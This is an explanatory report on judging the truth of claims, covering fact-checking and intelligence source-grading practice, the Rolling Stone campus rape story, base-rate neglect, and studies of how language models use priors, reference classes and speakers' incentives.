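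Lucas Graves, a journalism scholar, spent time among American fact-checkers for *Deciding What's True* (2016). He describes a routine in which they first ask the person who made a claim for evidence, then trace the claim to its origin and consult official data and experts. They generally avoid calling a false statement a lie, because that would be a judgment about what the speaker intended. So a fact-checker may consult a second expert when a source has an interest in the outcome, but the published verdict is about the statement.

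Professional verifiers don't start from general suspicion. Angie Holan, PolitiFact's editor, told Poynter (2018) that most of her sources were forthright, and that when she did meet deception, it usually came from someone with a particular viewpoint. Her experience amounts to a fairly high informal base rate for honesty.

### Checklists for spotting deception

Intelligence analysts deal with sources who may be working for an opponent, and they ask about motive more openly. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* explains a checklist devised by Randy Pherson, a former US intelligence analyst. An analyst first decides whether possible deception deserves attention. The warning signs are a record of deception, high stakes or convenient timing, a decision that depends on a single piece of information, and a way for the deceiver to find out whether the trick worked. The analyst then works through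 four groups of questions, which the right-hand column applies to the investor who bet against a manufacturer's shares and then accused it of faking safety tests.

| Group | What the analyst asks | The investor's accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | What would the source gain? Can it reach us, and could it produce the false material? What would exposure cost it? | The investor profits if the shares fall and needs only a social media account. A lawsuit is the main risk. |
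| Past opposition practices | Has this source, or others like it, deceived before? | Did earlier accusations against companies the investor had bet against hold up? |
| Manipulability of sources | Does someone who would gain control the information? | Did the test records come from a laboratory or from the investor? |
| Evaluation of evidence | Does the key evidence check out? Do other sources agree? Is anything missing that should be there? | Has there been a recall, a court filing or a halt in sales? |

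The Mind Collection treats deception as rather likely when someone has the motive, opportunity and means. This is too strong, because almost every investor, campaigner and journalist has a reason to publish a striking story, a place to publish it and the ability to write it, and most of them don't invent things. Questions about motive, opportunity and means are more useful for ruling deception out, since somebody who had no means of forging a document probably didn't forge it.

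The Mind Collection's worked example, from the film *Interstellar*, has the same weakness. A stranded astronaut sends back promising data about his planet. His record is spotless, nobody can check the data, and he will die unless a crew comes to his planet instead of another. The checklist leads to the conclusion that deception is plausible and that the crew should prepare for it. In the film the data are false, but an honest astronaut stranded on a good planet would have produced the same checklist answers. The answers therefore can't distinguish the two cases, though they do show how badly the crew needs a second source.

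Asking about deception can also mislead analysts. Richards Heuer, a veteran of US intelligence, warned that well-executed deception is almost undetectable, and that people who expect it see signs of it everywhere. Nobody seems to know whether asking does more good than harm in practice. RAND, a research institute, found that US intelligence agencies were promoting structured techniques of this kind while making little effort to test whether they improved analysis.

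### Grading the source apart from the story

During the Second World War, British naval intelligence developed a grading system, usually called the Admiralty system, that NATO still uses. An officer gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
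| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter reflects how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true, and the number reflects how probable the reported fact is given everything else known. A source's motives are therefore relevant to the letter, and the story's plausibility to the number.

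The bottom row is relevant to an unrefuted fabrication. A previously unused source gets an F, not an E. Information that resembles nothing on file gets a 6, and an officer should give a 5 only if it conflicts with other reports or an established pattern. A new account making an unprecedented accusation is therefore rated F6, the equivalent of "not enough information".

Analysts grade a source and its information separately because either grade can bias the other. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) gives the example of an excellent source who passes on third-hand information and says so. Sources with poor access or a poor record also sometimes supply critical information, which an analyst who dismisses everything they send will miss. The primer advises analysts to finish judging the information before thinking about who supplied it. An analyst whose opinion changes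 after combining the two judgments should be able to explain why.

Graders have trouble judging a source's reliability separately from a report's accuracy. The best early evidence is Samet's *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975), which tested 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course. Only about a quarter of them treated the two scales as independent. The others expected a reliable source's report to be graded as accurate, and an accurate report to come from a reliable source. When the captains estimated how likely a report was to be true, the accuracy grade (a number) influenced them much more than the reliability grade (a letter). Each captain was fairly consistent about what the grades meant as probabilities, but the captains differed widely from one another.

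Samet also describes an earlier army field exercise in which 87% of the reports officers graded had matching grades for source and information (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the instructors' answer about 15% of the time for the source and 49% for the information. A flow chart of simple questions did not help them.

The two grades should agree more often than chance, because reliable sources do send more true reports. The doctrine requires officers to make the judgments separately, but the results can still be related. The 74% is harder to defend, because a reader learns almost nothing about a report from a grade that three in four reports get.

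The system also gives no rule for combining the letter and the number, which somebody must eventually do. An A5 report, an improbable story from an excellent source, is the case Hume and Price argued about. Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single estimate of the probability that the report is true, using all the evidence, including the source's record. That estimate would be easier to use and to score afterwards, but it would hide whether a low figure came from distrust of the source or from the improbability of the story, and those two doubts call for different enquiries.

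### Richard Bradley's doubts about "A Rape on Campus"

On 19 November 2014 *Rolling Stone* published "A Rape on Campus" by Sabrina Rubin Erdely. The article said that seven men had raped a first-year student, "Jackie", at a University of Virginia fraternity house in 2012, apparently as an initiation rite. The university suspended its fraternities. No published source contradicted the account at the time.

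Five days later Richard Bradley, a magazine editor, wrote a blog post, *Is the Rolling Stone Story True?* (2014), saying that he did not believe the events had happened as described. He had interviewed nobody and worked only from the article.

Bradley started from his own experience of being fooled by Stephen Glass, a journalist he edited in the 1990s who fabricated dozens of stories. He had believed Glass because the stories fit what he was already inclined to believe. He concluded that editors should be most critical of stories that suit their biases, and he thought this one suited many, about fraternities, the American South and universities that hush up complaints. True stories also suit people's biases, so the fit didn't prove that the story was false. It does affect the likelihood ratio, because someone who invents a story can choose one that the audience is ready to accept.

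Bradley then argued that gang rape as an initiation rite would be rare and hard to keep secret. He associated premeditated gang rape mainly with war zones and violently misogynist cultures, though he admitted that he was no expert. He had no figures for either point, and the second was weak because the article existed only because somebody had talked. He also found some details unbelievable, such as Jackie walking bloodstained through a party without anyone noticing.

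Bradley's last set of reasons concerned the reporting. Erdely had neither named nor interviewed the three friends who, by Jackie's account, met her straight afterwards and disagreed over whether she should go to hospital. There was also no sign that Erdely had contacted the accused men. Bradley repeated several times that the story could be true.

On 1 December Jezebel's *'Is the UVA Rape Story a Gigantic Hoax?' Asks Idiot* dismissed the doubts as the vague suspicions of two men, Bradley and a writer at the magazine *Reason* who shared them. It argued that the alleged victim's anonymity proved nothing, because no credible outlet would name her without her consent. It also noted that Erdely had described weeks of fact-checking to the *Washington Post*, and questioned whether Bradley's failure to spot Glass's fabrications qualified him to spot a hoax. Liz Seccuro, a rape survivor and victims'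 advocate, objected to doubting a story because it sounds horrific. Bradley (2014) answered in *Liz Seccuro Speaks Out Against My "Rant"* that she had misrepresented him. A commenter on Bradley's first post who identified as a student at the university wrote that nobody at a packed, drunken party would notice a distraught woman leaving.

A base rate also supported the critics, since social scientists who analyse crime records estimate that 2 to 8% of rape allegations are false. But Hanna Rosin of *Slate*, quoted by Poynter (2015), pointed out that Erdely had called several universities and heard typical accounts before she found this sensational one. Choosing the most extreme account can raise the chance that it is false. Suppose a reporter hears 100 accounts, 95 true and 5 false, and picks the most dramatic. If a false account is ten times as likely as a true one to be the most dramatic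 (an invented figure), the chance that she has picked a false one is 50 in 145, or about a third.

Four days after Bradley's post, Paul Farhi of the *Washington Post* reported that Erdely would not say whether she knew the attackers' names. Around the same time, Erdely privately asked Jackie for the name of the man who had organised the attack, supposedly a fellow lifeguard. Jackie was unsure how to spell it, and Erdely could not confirm that he worked at the pool or belonged to the fraternity. On 5 December, eleven days after Bradley's post, *Rolling Stone* effectively withdrew the account.

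The magazine asked Columbia University's journalism school to find out what had gone wrong, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) published the result as *Rolling Stone's investigation*. The three friends denied the quotes the article attributed to them, and all three would have talked to Erdely if she had called. Two of them recalled that Jackie had described an assault that night, but it was different from the one in the article. They had told the *Post* that she did not look battered or bloodied, according to Reason's *Rolling Stone's UVA Rape Story Just Took Another Massive Hit*. The fraternity found no party on that date in its bank records or social media archives, and none of its members worked as lifeguards. After four months, the police reported "no substantive basis" for the account in the article.

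*Rolling Stone* formally retracted the article on 5 April 2015, Time reported. In November 2016 a jury found that Erdely had defamed Nicole Eramo, a university administrator, with actual malice (Thoet, 2016, *Rolling Stone's discredited U.Va. rape exposé defamed administrator, jury finds*). The jury awarded Eramo $3 million, with Erdely to pay $2 million and the magazine $1 million (Fortune, 2016).

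Bradley was right to doubt the article, but some of his reasons were better than others. The most useful were the gaps in the reporting, because other journalists could see from them whom to call. His views on how often such crimes occur did nothing to settle whether the story was true. He also wrongly predicted that nobody could ever disprove the story and that the magazine would stand by it. In *Jann Wenner's Dishonest "Note to Our Readers"*, Bradley (2015) correctly distinguishes between the bloggers, including himself, who first questioned the article and the *Post*, which first reported errors in it. CJR calls his doubts "early if speculative".

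Asking who would gain from the story did little to expose it, and may have protected it. Jackie was anonymous and had asked for nothing. Erdely and her editor saw her as a whistleblower and could not imagine that she would invent such an account. Erdely was suspicious of the university instead, because it had a reputation to defend and refused her some interviews. She remembered thinking, "What are they hiding." But US privacy law severely restricts what a university can disclose about a student, so its silence was almost no evidence that it was hiding something.

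Erdely also counted Jackie's account several times. She thought Jackie had a "stamp of credibility" because a university employee had introduced them, and the same employee had mentioned the case to a Senate committee. The university was looking into the fraternity over allegations from Jackie and two other women. All the information Erdely, the employee and the university had about those two women came from Jackie. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's primer lists it among the hazards of judging information.

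One successful doubt is also weak evidence of how often such doubts succeed, and people remember this one because it was right. Further down the comments on Bradley's post, another reader applied the same kind of reasoning to the true story of the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden, asking why the most wanted man in the world had no guard dog and why he was still in the house after a helicopter crashed next door.

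### Can implausibility justify a verdict?

Fact-checkers' published rules don't treat implausibility as sufficient grounds for a verdict. Many fact-checking organisations have joined the International Fact-Checking Network, whose code of principles commits signatories to giving their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work. A verdict based only on a story sounding unlikely would leave readers with nothing to repeat. Snopes rates claims "Unproven" when there isn't enough evidence to establish them but nobody can definitively disprove them.

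PolitiFact comes closest to an exception. It places the burden of proof on the person who makes a claim, so its staff can rate a claim false when the speaker offers no evidence and they find none themselves. This explains verdicts like the five in Glockner and colleagues' sample that relied on the lack of trusted support. Missing evidence is a stronger reason to reject a claim than its oddness, because fact-checkers conclude that evidence is missing only after asking the speaker, searching the records and talking to people who would know.

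In the first hours of a story, before sources have responded, a fact-checker does not have that basis yet. Urbani advises being open at that stage about what is known and what isn't. Bradley could publish his suspicion then because he was writing on his own blog and presented it as a suspicion, but a fact-checking organisation with the same evidence would have had to call people before reaching a verdict.

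## How language models handle base rates

A checker that judges new stories by plausibility depends on base rates, but people often give base rates too little weight once they have specific information, even when they are told the figure. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

### Engineers, lawyers and mammograms

In the best-known experiment, from *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and picked five at random. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions and estimated how likely each man was to be an engineer. One of them, Jack, was a careful man of 45 who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

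We can check the answers without knowing how much Jack's hobbies reveal, because the likelihood ratio of a description is the same for both groups and cancels out when we compare them. The odds that Jack is an engineer should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times as high in the group with more engineers. If the group with fewer engineers says 50%, the other should say about 84%. The averages over the five descriptions were 50% and 55%.

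People used the base rate when they had no other information. When asked the chance that a man they knew nothing about was an engineer, the two groups correctly gave the base rates they had been told, 30% and 70%. But when they read about Dick, a married man of 30 whose description revealed nothing about his job, both groups said 50%. The uninformative description made their estimates worse because it led them to ignore the base rate. The names, dates and dialogue in a news story can have the same effect on a reader if someone inventing the story could have supplied them as easily as a reporter.

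People can neglect the base rate even when they distrust the specific information. Kahneman and Tversky showed 114 psychology graduate students a description of Tom W., a tidy, unsociable man, and asked which subject he was probably studying. More than 95% thought computer science more likely than humanities or education, although other people had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The description came from a type of personality test that the same students expected to identify the right subject only 23% of the time.

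Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) argue in *Presentation and Content* that whether people neglect base rates depends on how they picture the problem, and that in the engineer-lawyer task they must picture the descriptions as random draws to use the base rates.

The wording of the figures also matters. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard medical example, in which 1% of women screened have breast cancer, the scan detects 80% of cancers, and it clears 90% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive scan has cancer is hard to see from these percentages, but easier to see from counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, while 99 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. So 8 of the 107 positive results, or about 7%, come from women with cancer.

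Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, proposed giving people counts instead of probabilities, a format now known as natural frequencies. It helps, but most people still get the answer wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved such problems when given probabilities and 24% when given counts. Physicians did better, with 46% reaching the right answer from counts in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999).

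### Can models do the arithmetic?

A language model can go wrong with a base rate in three ways. It may lack a good figure, such as how often manufacturers fake safety tests. It may have the figure but leave it out of the calculation. Or it may use a correct figure for the wrong comparison class (the set of cases it treats as similar to the one in question).

Leaving out a known figure is the easiest fault to test, because an experimenter can state the figure and work out the right answer. *DIAG* (2026), a paper on training small models in mathematics, gives an example. Machine A makes 60% of a factory's products, and 5% of its output is defective. Machine B makes the other 40%, and 3% of its output is defective. A small model was asked how likely it was that a defective product came from A. It answered 5/8, because it compared only the defect rates. Weighting each rate by the machine's share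 of production gives 5/7. The model also checked that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to 1, but any wrong answer of this form would pass that check.

The mistake is small here because the two machines make similar amounts. If A made only 1% of the products, the same shortcut would still give 62.5%, but the correct answer would be 1.7%. Startling news stories resemble this second case. A model that judges a report only by how well it fits a real fraud, and ignores how rare such frauds are, can overestimate the chance that the report is true by a factor of almost forty.

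Larger and newer models make fewer errors of this kind. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave several models ten questions that psychologists had used to reveal mistaken beliefs in people. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, the small version of its successor answered five, and the large version answered all ten. These models are now old, and the result is limited evidence about base rates. The questions are well known, so the models may have seen the answers in training. The question labelled base-rate neglect is the Linda problem, which tests a different mistake, in which people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller at all.

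Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, ruled out memorised answers by generating new problems. Their program invents classes of protein, experiments that tell them apart, and the probabilities that link the two. A model receives a prior, then repeatedly chooses an experiment, sees the result and updates its probabilities. The researchers compare its figures with those from Bayes' rule. Models that answered without reasoning generally broke the rule. Modern models that reasoned before answering calculated the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct posterior on problems with no exact formula.

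That paper, which appeared in October 2026, is the best guide to current models. It suggests that older findings about bad arithmetic now apply mainly to models that answer immediately. Those models still matter because a service that screens thousands of posts may not pay for reasoning on each one. However, the protein problems include a prior and the probabilities of each result, which a news story does not, so a model that is good at arithmetic can still make a bad estimate.

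Filbry and colleagues also used a consistency test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, anyone who bet on both at those odds would pay $1.10 and get back $1.00 whatever happened. A fact-checker could ask a model in separate conversations how likely a story is to be true and how likely it is to be false, and distrust both answers if they don't add up to 100%.

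### A doubtful cure

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, measured biases in three older models and tried to remove them. They asked each question twice, once with a feature that tends to mislead people and once without it. Their judgment questions cover base-rate neglect, anchoring on an irrelevant number, the sunk-cost fallacy, and status quo bias. On these questions, the misleading feature shifted the models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Huang and colleagues pool the four biases, so the results don't show how much of the shift came from base-rate neglect.

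Prompts that warned the models against bias lowered accuracy on the judgment questions by 4.4%. Huang and colleagues then tried activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They recorded these numbers under a prompt that encouraged a bias and under one that discouraged it, then subtracted the difference while the model was answering questions. Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26–32% across all the types of bias they studied. One model, Llama, kept nearly all its ability on 25 other benchmarks, but Qwen lost up to 19 points when they steered it against judgment biases.

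There are two reasons to doubt that steering would teach a fact-checker to use base rates. Steering in a random direction also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better, so much of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. More seriously, the prompt that discouraged judgment biases included the statement that "prior examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance". Because a base rate is a count of similar situations, a model steered by this prompt might rely on base rates less than before.

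### Where a model's prior comes from

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) examined the priors of small open models, the probabilities they start with. The researchers gave each model 50 variations on "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured the probability it gave to "heads" as the next word. Every model favoured heads. This may be only because people write "heads" more often than "tails", but a model that takes its priors from how often people write about things would also overestimate how common plane crashes and murders are.

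The researchers then told the models how often the coin landed on heads. Models without instruction training mostly kept giving heads a probability of about 60–80%, whatever the stated rate. Instruction-trained models did slightly better, especially when the stated rate was 0% or 100%. Showing the models actual flips worked better than stating the rate. Three examples improved the estimates considerably, but 100 did not remove the error completely.

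Gupta and colleagues conclude that models update in a roughly Bayesian way and go wrong mainly because they start from poor priors. Their figures suggest the updating is worse than this. In one test, the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% after fifty flips, and the researchers could match the models' answers only by assuming that old flips counted for less and less. Depending on the model, the best match had each earlier flip keep between 31% and 91% of its weight with every new flip. At 91%, a model is effectively using the last eleven flips, and at 31% only the last one or two.

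Giving old flips less weight is sensible if the coin might change, as it did here. But if a fact-checker treated evidence this way, the latest article could outweigh everything before it, including the base rate. Some forecasting models do drop the base rate after they read an article. The coin experiments used small models. Size made little difference among them, but the experiments don't show how a much larger model that reasons before answering would behave.

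A model can also give an answer that looks right without really using its prior. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) ran five experiments with over 5,000 trials on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They repeated a 2019 study that Banaji and two colleagues did with people. In one task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, learned that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated again. It also stated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery.

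Both models initially rated the man as more likely to be the doctor, with median estimates of 73% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude. After being told about the surgery, they moved close to the answer that Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates, and they performed almost as well as people. But in 99–100% of trials they had estimated that no nurse ever performs surgery, whereas people had allowed that a few do. On the models' estimate, anybody who has performed surgery must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the models would use a base rate when the evidence is only suggestive, as it is for most new stories.

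The order of the questions also changed the answers. When Claude had to say how many nurses perform surgery before it gave its estimates, it was 100% certain in all 210 trials. When that question came last, its median answer was 95%.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, offer a way of finding out whether a model has a bad prior or updates badly. They ask it separately for its prior, for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and for its posterior. They then calculate the posterior that follows from the other answers. Take the retired inspector who accuses a manufacturer of faking safety tests, with a likelihood ratio of 30. These two invented models both end up far above the 13% that a prior of 0.5% would justify:

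| | Stated prior | Stated posterior | Posterior by Bayes' rule from the stated prior | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5% | 70% | 13% | Bad update |
| Model B | 20% | 88% | 88% | Bad prior |

Model A needs a calculator or training in Bayesian updating, while Model B needs better information about how often manufacturers fake tests. Correcting only Model B's prior would leave its stated posterior at 88%, so Atwell and colleagues also update the posterior to match.

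### One accusation, two comparison classes

A model can know the relevant rates and calculate correctly but still get a bad answer if it chooses the wrong comparison class. Suppose the manufacturer paid a fine four years ago for falsifying emissions records. It now belongs to two classes, and the figures for both are invented.

| Comparison class | Prior odds of faked tests | After the inspector's report (ratio 30) | After the report of an investor who profits if the shares fall (ratio 3) |
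|---|---|---|---|
| All comparable manufacturers | 1 to 200 | 13% | 1.5% |
| Manufacturers fined for falsifying records | 1 to 9 | 77% | 25% |

The inspector's report is the same in both rows, but the story is probably false in one and probably true in the other. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach, who pointed out in 1949 that the same event can belong to many classes, each giving it a different probability. The paper argues that this is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities rather than discover them in events.

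A fact-checker has to pick one base rate even when several are correct. About one in 200 of all the manufacturers faked tests, as did one in ten of those fined for falsifying other records, and checking these figures against outcomes won't show which to use. The narrower class is more relevant here, since a company that has falsified one kind of record may well falsify another. But narrow classes contain few cases. If only ten manufacturers have paid such a fine and one of them faked its tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the checker uses the fine to choose the class, it must not count the fine again as evidence against the company.

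How often an event happens is easy to confuse with how often reports of it are true. If 13% of accusations by inspectors turn out to be true, that figure already accounts for how reliable inspectors are. A model that started from 13% and then multiplied the odds by 30 for the inspector's report would get 82%, because it would count the same report twice, as though a second inspector had independently confirmed the accusation.

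People with an interest in the answer can choose a reference class that suits them. The manufacturer's lawyers would prefer to compare it with every certified company, and the investor would prefer to compare it with those that have been fined. The wording of a question can also determine which class a language model uses, without anybody noticing. "How often do manufacturers fake safety tests?" and "How often do companies that have falsified records do it again?" can lead the model to different numbers.

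One partial remedy is to make a model consider several comparison classes. A prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) has the model list different classes before it looks at the details of a question, estimate a probability from each, and average the estimates, giving more weight to the more informative classes. For the manufacturer, equal weights on the two classes would give the inspector's story a probability of 62%, while a weight of 90% on the broad class would give it 31%. The prompt makes the choice between classes explicit, but the model still has to make that choice when it sets the weights.

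The factory, coin and protein problems cannot test how well models choose a reference class, because each problem has only one sensible class. A good test would use claims that fit several classes and score models on whether their estimates matched what later happened.

### What a flag is worth

Prevalence, the share of the stories a checker reads that are false, is also a base rate, and it affects how much anyone should trust the checker's verdicts. If a detector catches 90% of false stories and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, a smaller share of its flags will be correct when false stories are rarer.

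| Share of stories that are false | False stories flagged | True stories flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged stories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,100 | 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 16% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 99.9% |

The detector is the same in every row and labels 90% of the stories correctly. But when only 2% of stories are false, five of every six it flags are true. The arithmetic is the same as for the mammogram. For 90% of its flags to be right at that prevalence, the detector would have to flag only about 0.2% of true stories, instead of the 10% it flags now.

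Fact-checking datasets resemble the top of the table. Glockner and colleagues found that over 90% of the claims PolitiFact selected in 2021 were at least partly wrong. Ordinary news reading is much closer to the bottom. In 2020, Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated that fake news made up about 0.15% of Americans' daily media use and news of all kinds at most about 14%, so fake news was roughly 1% of the news people consumed.

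The two figures measure different things. PolitiFact rates single statements and counts merely misleading ones as less than correct. Allen and colleagues counted fake news by publisher, which leaves out false stories in ordinary outlets and much of what people post on social media. Still, the difference is large enough that a checker with an excellent score on PolitiFact's claims could be wrong about most of the stories it flags as false if somebody built it into a web browser to scan everything.

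The share of false stories among those a tool checks also depends on how people use it. If users paste in only stories that already look suspicious to them, that share will be far above 1%, though probably below PolitiFact's. Developers could estimate it by checking a random sample of what users submit. Flags can still be useful when prevalence is low. In the 2% row, a flagged story is nearly eight times as likely to be false as an average one, which is a good reason to have a person check it but not enough to tell readers that it is false.

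### Base rates about groups of people

Some base rates describe the people who make claims. For example, if 10% of reports from accounts in one region were false, against 5% in another, a checker that knew nothing else about an account would make more accurate estimates on average by considering its region. Many people would still think it wrong to doubt a speaker because of where they live.

Vitali and Banaji tested how models react to someone who uses a group base rate. GPT-4o and Claude first estimated whether a man or a woman was an airline's pilot or its flight attendant, and both used the fact that most pilots are men. After some unrelated questions, they read about Person X, who had learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and then said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence.

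People had given Person X median ratings of 3 to 4, while GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1. In an earlier experiment, the models also rated similar statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers harshly, whereas people had rated these less harshly than statements about doctors. When the researchers asked the models to divide imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to a Person X who favoured the man and 15 cents to one who called the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave about the same to both.

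Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models criticised another person for the kind of reasoning they had just used themselves. They consider another explanation, that the models took the statement as evidence that Person X is prejudiced, and respond that the models had made an equivalent judgment in the same session.

Another defence of the low accuracy ratings comes from the models' own figures. If no nurse performs surgery, as both models had said in the hospital task, then a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are both certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong. Person X is right only if some nurses perform surgery. For example, if 60% of doctors and 5% of nurses do, and the man's starting chance of being a doctor is 67%, then once we know that both have performed surgery, the chance is 96% for the man and 86% for the woman. This defence does not explain why Claude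 gave the lowest possible score for fairness and justness in every trial.

On other tests, models mostly refuse to guess from group membership. Huang and colleagues used a benchmark of short scenes about people from different social groups, in which the text doesn't reveal who did what. The three models correctly answered "Cannot be determined" in 83–91% of the unclear cases. The benchmark counts any guess as an error, even one that the statistics would support, so its scoring reflects one position in the debate about fairness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

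People who favour using group rates argue that ignoring relevant information also harms people. If a checker believes more false accusations because it refuses to consider who tends to make them, it harms the people falsely accused. Supporters of group rates can also point out that checkers already use them for some groups, such as investors who have bet against the company they are accusing.

One objection to relying on base rates is that it can penalize the honest majority. Suppose 10% of reports from one region are false, compared with 5% from another, and a checker passes on only reports that it considers at least 92% likely to be true. If it judges by region alone, it will block every report from the first region, although nine in ten are true, and pass on every report from the second. The rates may also be distorted. Fact-checkers who examine one region more closely will find more falsehoods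 there, and a checker that learns from their verdicts will then send them back to that region. Finally, some people hold that a person has a right to be judged on what they have done, whatever the statistics.

The investor is a different case because the bet is a reason to make this particular accusation, and the investor chose to place it. Living in a region is neither a reason to make the accusation nor a choice. Party membership is harder to classify. People choose their party and it can give them a motive, but discounting speakers by party would reproduce partisan distrust.

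A checker can often avoid the dispute by using a speaker's own record. Suppose it gives the regional rate the same weight as ten earlier reports. If an account's first forty reports all prove true, the checker's estimate of the chance that the next one is false falls to 2% for the first region and 1% for the second, so the region hardly matters. The choice between accuracy and fairness is hardest for new accounts, because they have no record.

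## Whether models discount sources with something to gain

To discount the investor's accusation against the manufacturer, a language model has to recognize that the investor profits from being believed, then lower its estimate that the accusation is true. Researchers have tested both steps since 2025, mostly with recommendations, advertisements and office messages rather than news. Models usually recognize the incentive but adjust for it much less reliably, especially when the text is long or several sources compete.

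### Advice and overheard answers

Wu and colleagues ran three experiments, each closer to real text than the last. The first is a game that psychologists had already tried on people. Player 1 sees a picture of blue and yellow circles and estimates how many more are blue than yellow. Player 2 estimates the same difference from a harder picture, then sees a number from Player 1 and may revise. The number is either advice, which Player 1 is free to falsify, or Player 1's real answer, which Player 2 has "spied". In one version, both players earn a dollar whenever either is right. In another, only the player with more right answers earns anything, so Player 1 has a reason to mislead.

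GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. As Player 2, they shifted their answers further towards answers they had spied on than towards advice, as people do, and they shifted further when the players' interests aligned. The instructions made this easy because they stated that advice need not be honest and that spying always revealed the true guess.

When the models reasoned in writing before revising, they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four cases. People moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for spied answers. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning can amplify trust. But the models may have moved so far because they were bad at the game. Their first guesses were right 16–43% of the time, against 55% for people, and a player who often miscounts has good reason to rely on someone who saw a clearer picture.

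### Sixteen speakers with different incentives

The second experiment reused the stories about credit cards, houses and medicines that Oktar and colleagues had given to people. For each of the 16 combinations of speaker and incentive, a model rated the product from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, it rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much the speaker would value the money.

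Wu and colleagues put those last two ratings into the rational model, which predicted how good the product should seem to someone with those views of the speakers. They then correlated the predictions with the language model's actual product ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
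|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3-4B (small) | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The reasoning models did worse than the larger ordinary ones. Part of the difference may be noise, because the researchers ran each reasoning model 10 times per question and most of the others 40 times. Noise doesn't explain DeepSeek-R1's average, which combines two very different results. The correlation was 0.79 when the prompt described the recommendation as made to the model itself, but −0.14 when a user reported the recommendation and asked the model's opinion, which is the situation an AI fact-checker is in.

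Wu and colleagues go too far in describing that −0.14 as complete insensitivity to the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. In the same condition, DeepSeek-R1's product ratings still correlated with people's at 0.45, and people do respond to trustworthiness and incentives. The rational model's predictions from DeepSeek-R1's own trust and incentive ratings correlated with people's answers at only 0.16. So DeepSeek-R1's ratings of the speakers may have been odder than its final judgments, and those judgments more sensible than the −0.14 suggests.

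### What a correlation with the rational model leaves out

The correlation measures whether a model's product ratings follow from its own opinions of the speakers, not whether those opinions are right or how much the model discounts them. Here are three invented models, each rating the card after hearing from a partner with no bonus, a friend with a $10 bonus, a neighbour with a $100 bonus and a stranger with a $1,000 bonus.

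| Invented model | Predictions from its own views of the speakers | Its ratings of the card | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 70, 60, 50 | 80, 70, 60, 50 | 1 |
| B | 80, 70, 60, 50 | 95, 94, 93, 92 | 1 |
| C | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 1 |

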